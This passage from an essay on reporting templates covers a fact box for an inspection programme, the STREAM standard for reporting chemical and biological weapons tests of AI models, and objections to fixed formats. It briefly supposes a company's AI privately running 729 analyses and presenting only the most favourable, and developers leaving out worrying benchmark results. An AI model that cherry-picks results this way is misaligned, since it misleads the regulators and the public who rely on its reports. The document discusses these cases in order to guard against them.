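| Risks without and with the programme | Serious failures: 4 and 2. Needless shutdowns: 30 and 34 | Fact boxes with such pairs improve comprehension |
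| Both effect measures | Failures: 50% lower, 2 fewer. Shutdowns: 13% higher, 4 more | Relative figures still persuade when absolute ones appear beside them |
| Denominator and period | Per 10,000 site-years, over ten years | Some effects of changing the denominator, but not this entry |
| Chart with an axis from zero | Bars for all four risks | Truncation exaggerates differences, but nobody has tested the rule in briefings |
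| Number of analyses run, and their range | 729, from no benefit to a 50% reduction | A cue about unseen funds helped investors, but nobody has tested this entry |
| Log of every run, held by someone else | Kept by the safety regulator | Not tested |

The fifth entry would change the message most, because it shows that the company picked the most favourable of 729 results. The first four are consistent with a programme that reliably halves failures. Researchers don't seem to have tested the whole template on officials, or checked whether AI systems fill it in honestly.

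The log is the hardest part to get right because, if the company has its own copy of the data, its AI can try all 729 analyses in private and then run the best one on the logged system. The regulator could prevent this by holding back the newest data until the company submits its finished analysis code, then running that code once. Registering only the model and its instructions would be weaker, because the company could repeat the run until it got an answer it liked.

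This arrangement would not show whether the chosen analysis was typical of what others would have done. A multiverse analysis or an m-value could help show that.

### Reporting tests of AI systems

AI developers are also presenters when they publish safety test results. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They developed it with 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society, and include a three-page template.

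The checklist includes the exact model version, the active safeguards, the number of runs, the uncertainty, and a comparison with human performance or an explanation of why there isn't one. Developers should also state what result would have proved their conclusion wrong, and whether they registered that condition in advance. The entry on safeguards matters because a model can look harmless with them on and still be dangerous if users get around them.

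STREAM covers how developers report a test, not how good the test was. It requires a developer to state how many times it ran a published test, but its summary checklist has no entry for how many other tests the developer ran and left out. Ten careful runs of one reassuring benchmark would satisfy the entry on runs even if five unreported benchmarks had given worrying results. The inspection template tries to close this gap.

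When details are too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer show them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include that body's statement in the report. The same body could keep the log of tests.

### Objections to fixed formats

Whoever writes a template also frames the decision. Schwartz and Woloshin acknowledge that making a fact box "requires many decisions", including which trials and outcomes to use, and they wrote a handbook so that others could follow the same rules. The inspection template gives serious failures and needless shutdowns equal space, which may suggest that they matter equally, and it leaves out the cost of inspections. A site owner might want to add that cost, and a union might want to add injuries. The choice would be fairer, though not neutral, if people with opposing interests agreed on the entries before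 anyone saw the results.

A fixed format can also hide whatever is unusual about a case. Suppose all the benefit of inspections comes from a few hazardous sites. The average of 2 fewer failures per 10,000 site-years would be correct, but it would understate the benefit at those sites and overstate it at the rest. A template therefore needs a space for unplanned findings, clearly labelled as unplanned. CONSORT (Hopewell and colleagues) permits extra analyses if they are identified as such, and doesn't impose a rigid structure on the article.

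Presenters can exploit whatever a template doesn't cover, as they can with the rules on adjusted profits. A company that must report serious failures could narrow its definition of "serious", or offer inspections first to sites that were already improving. A regulator could fix the definition and choose the sites at random, but the company would still decide which safety programmes to put forward for testing.
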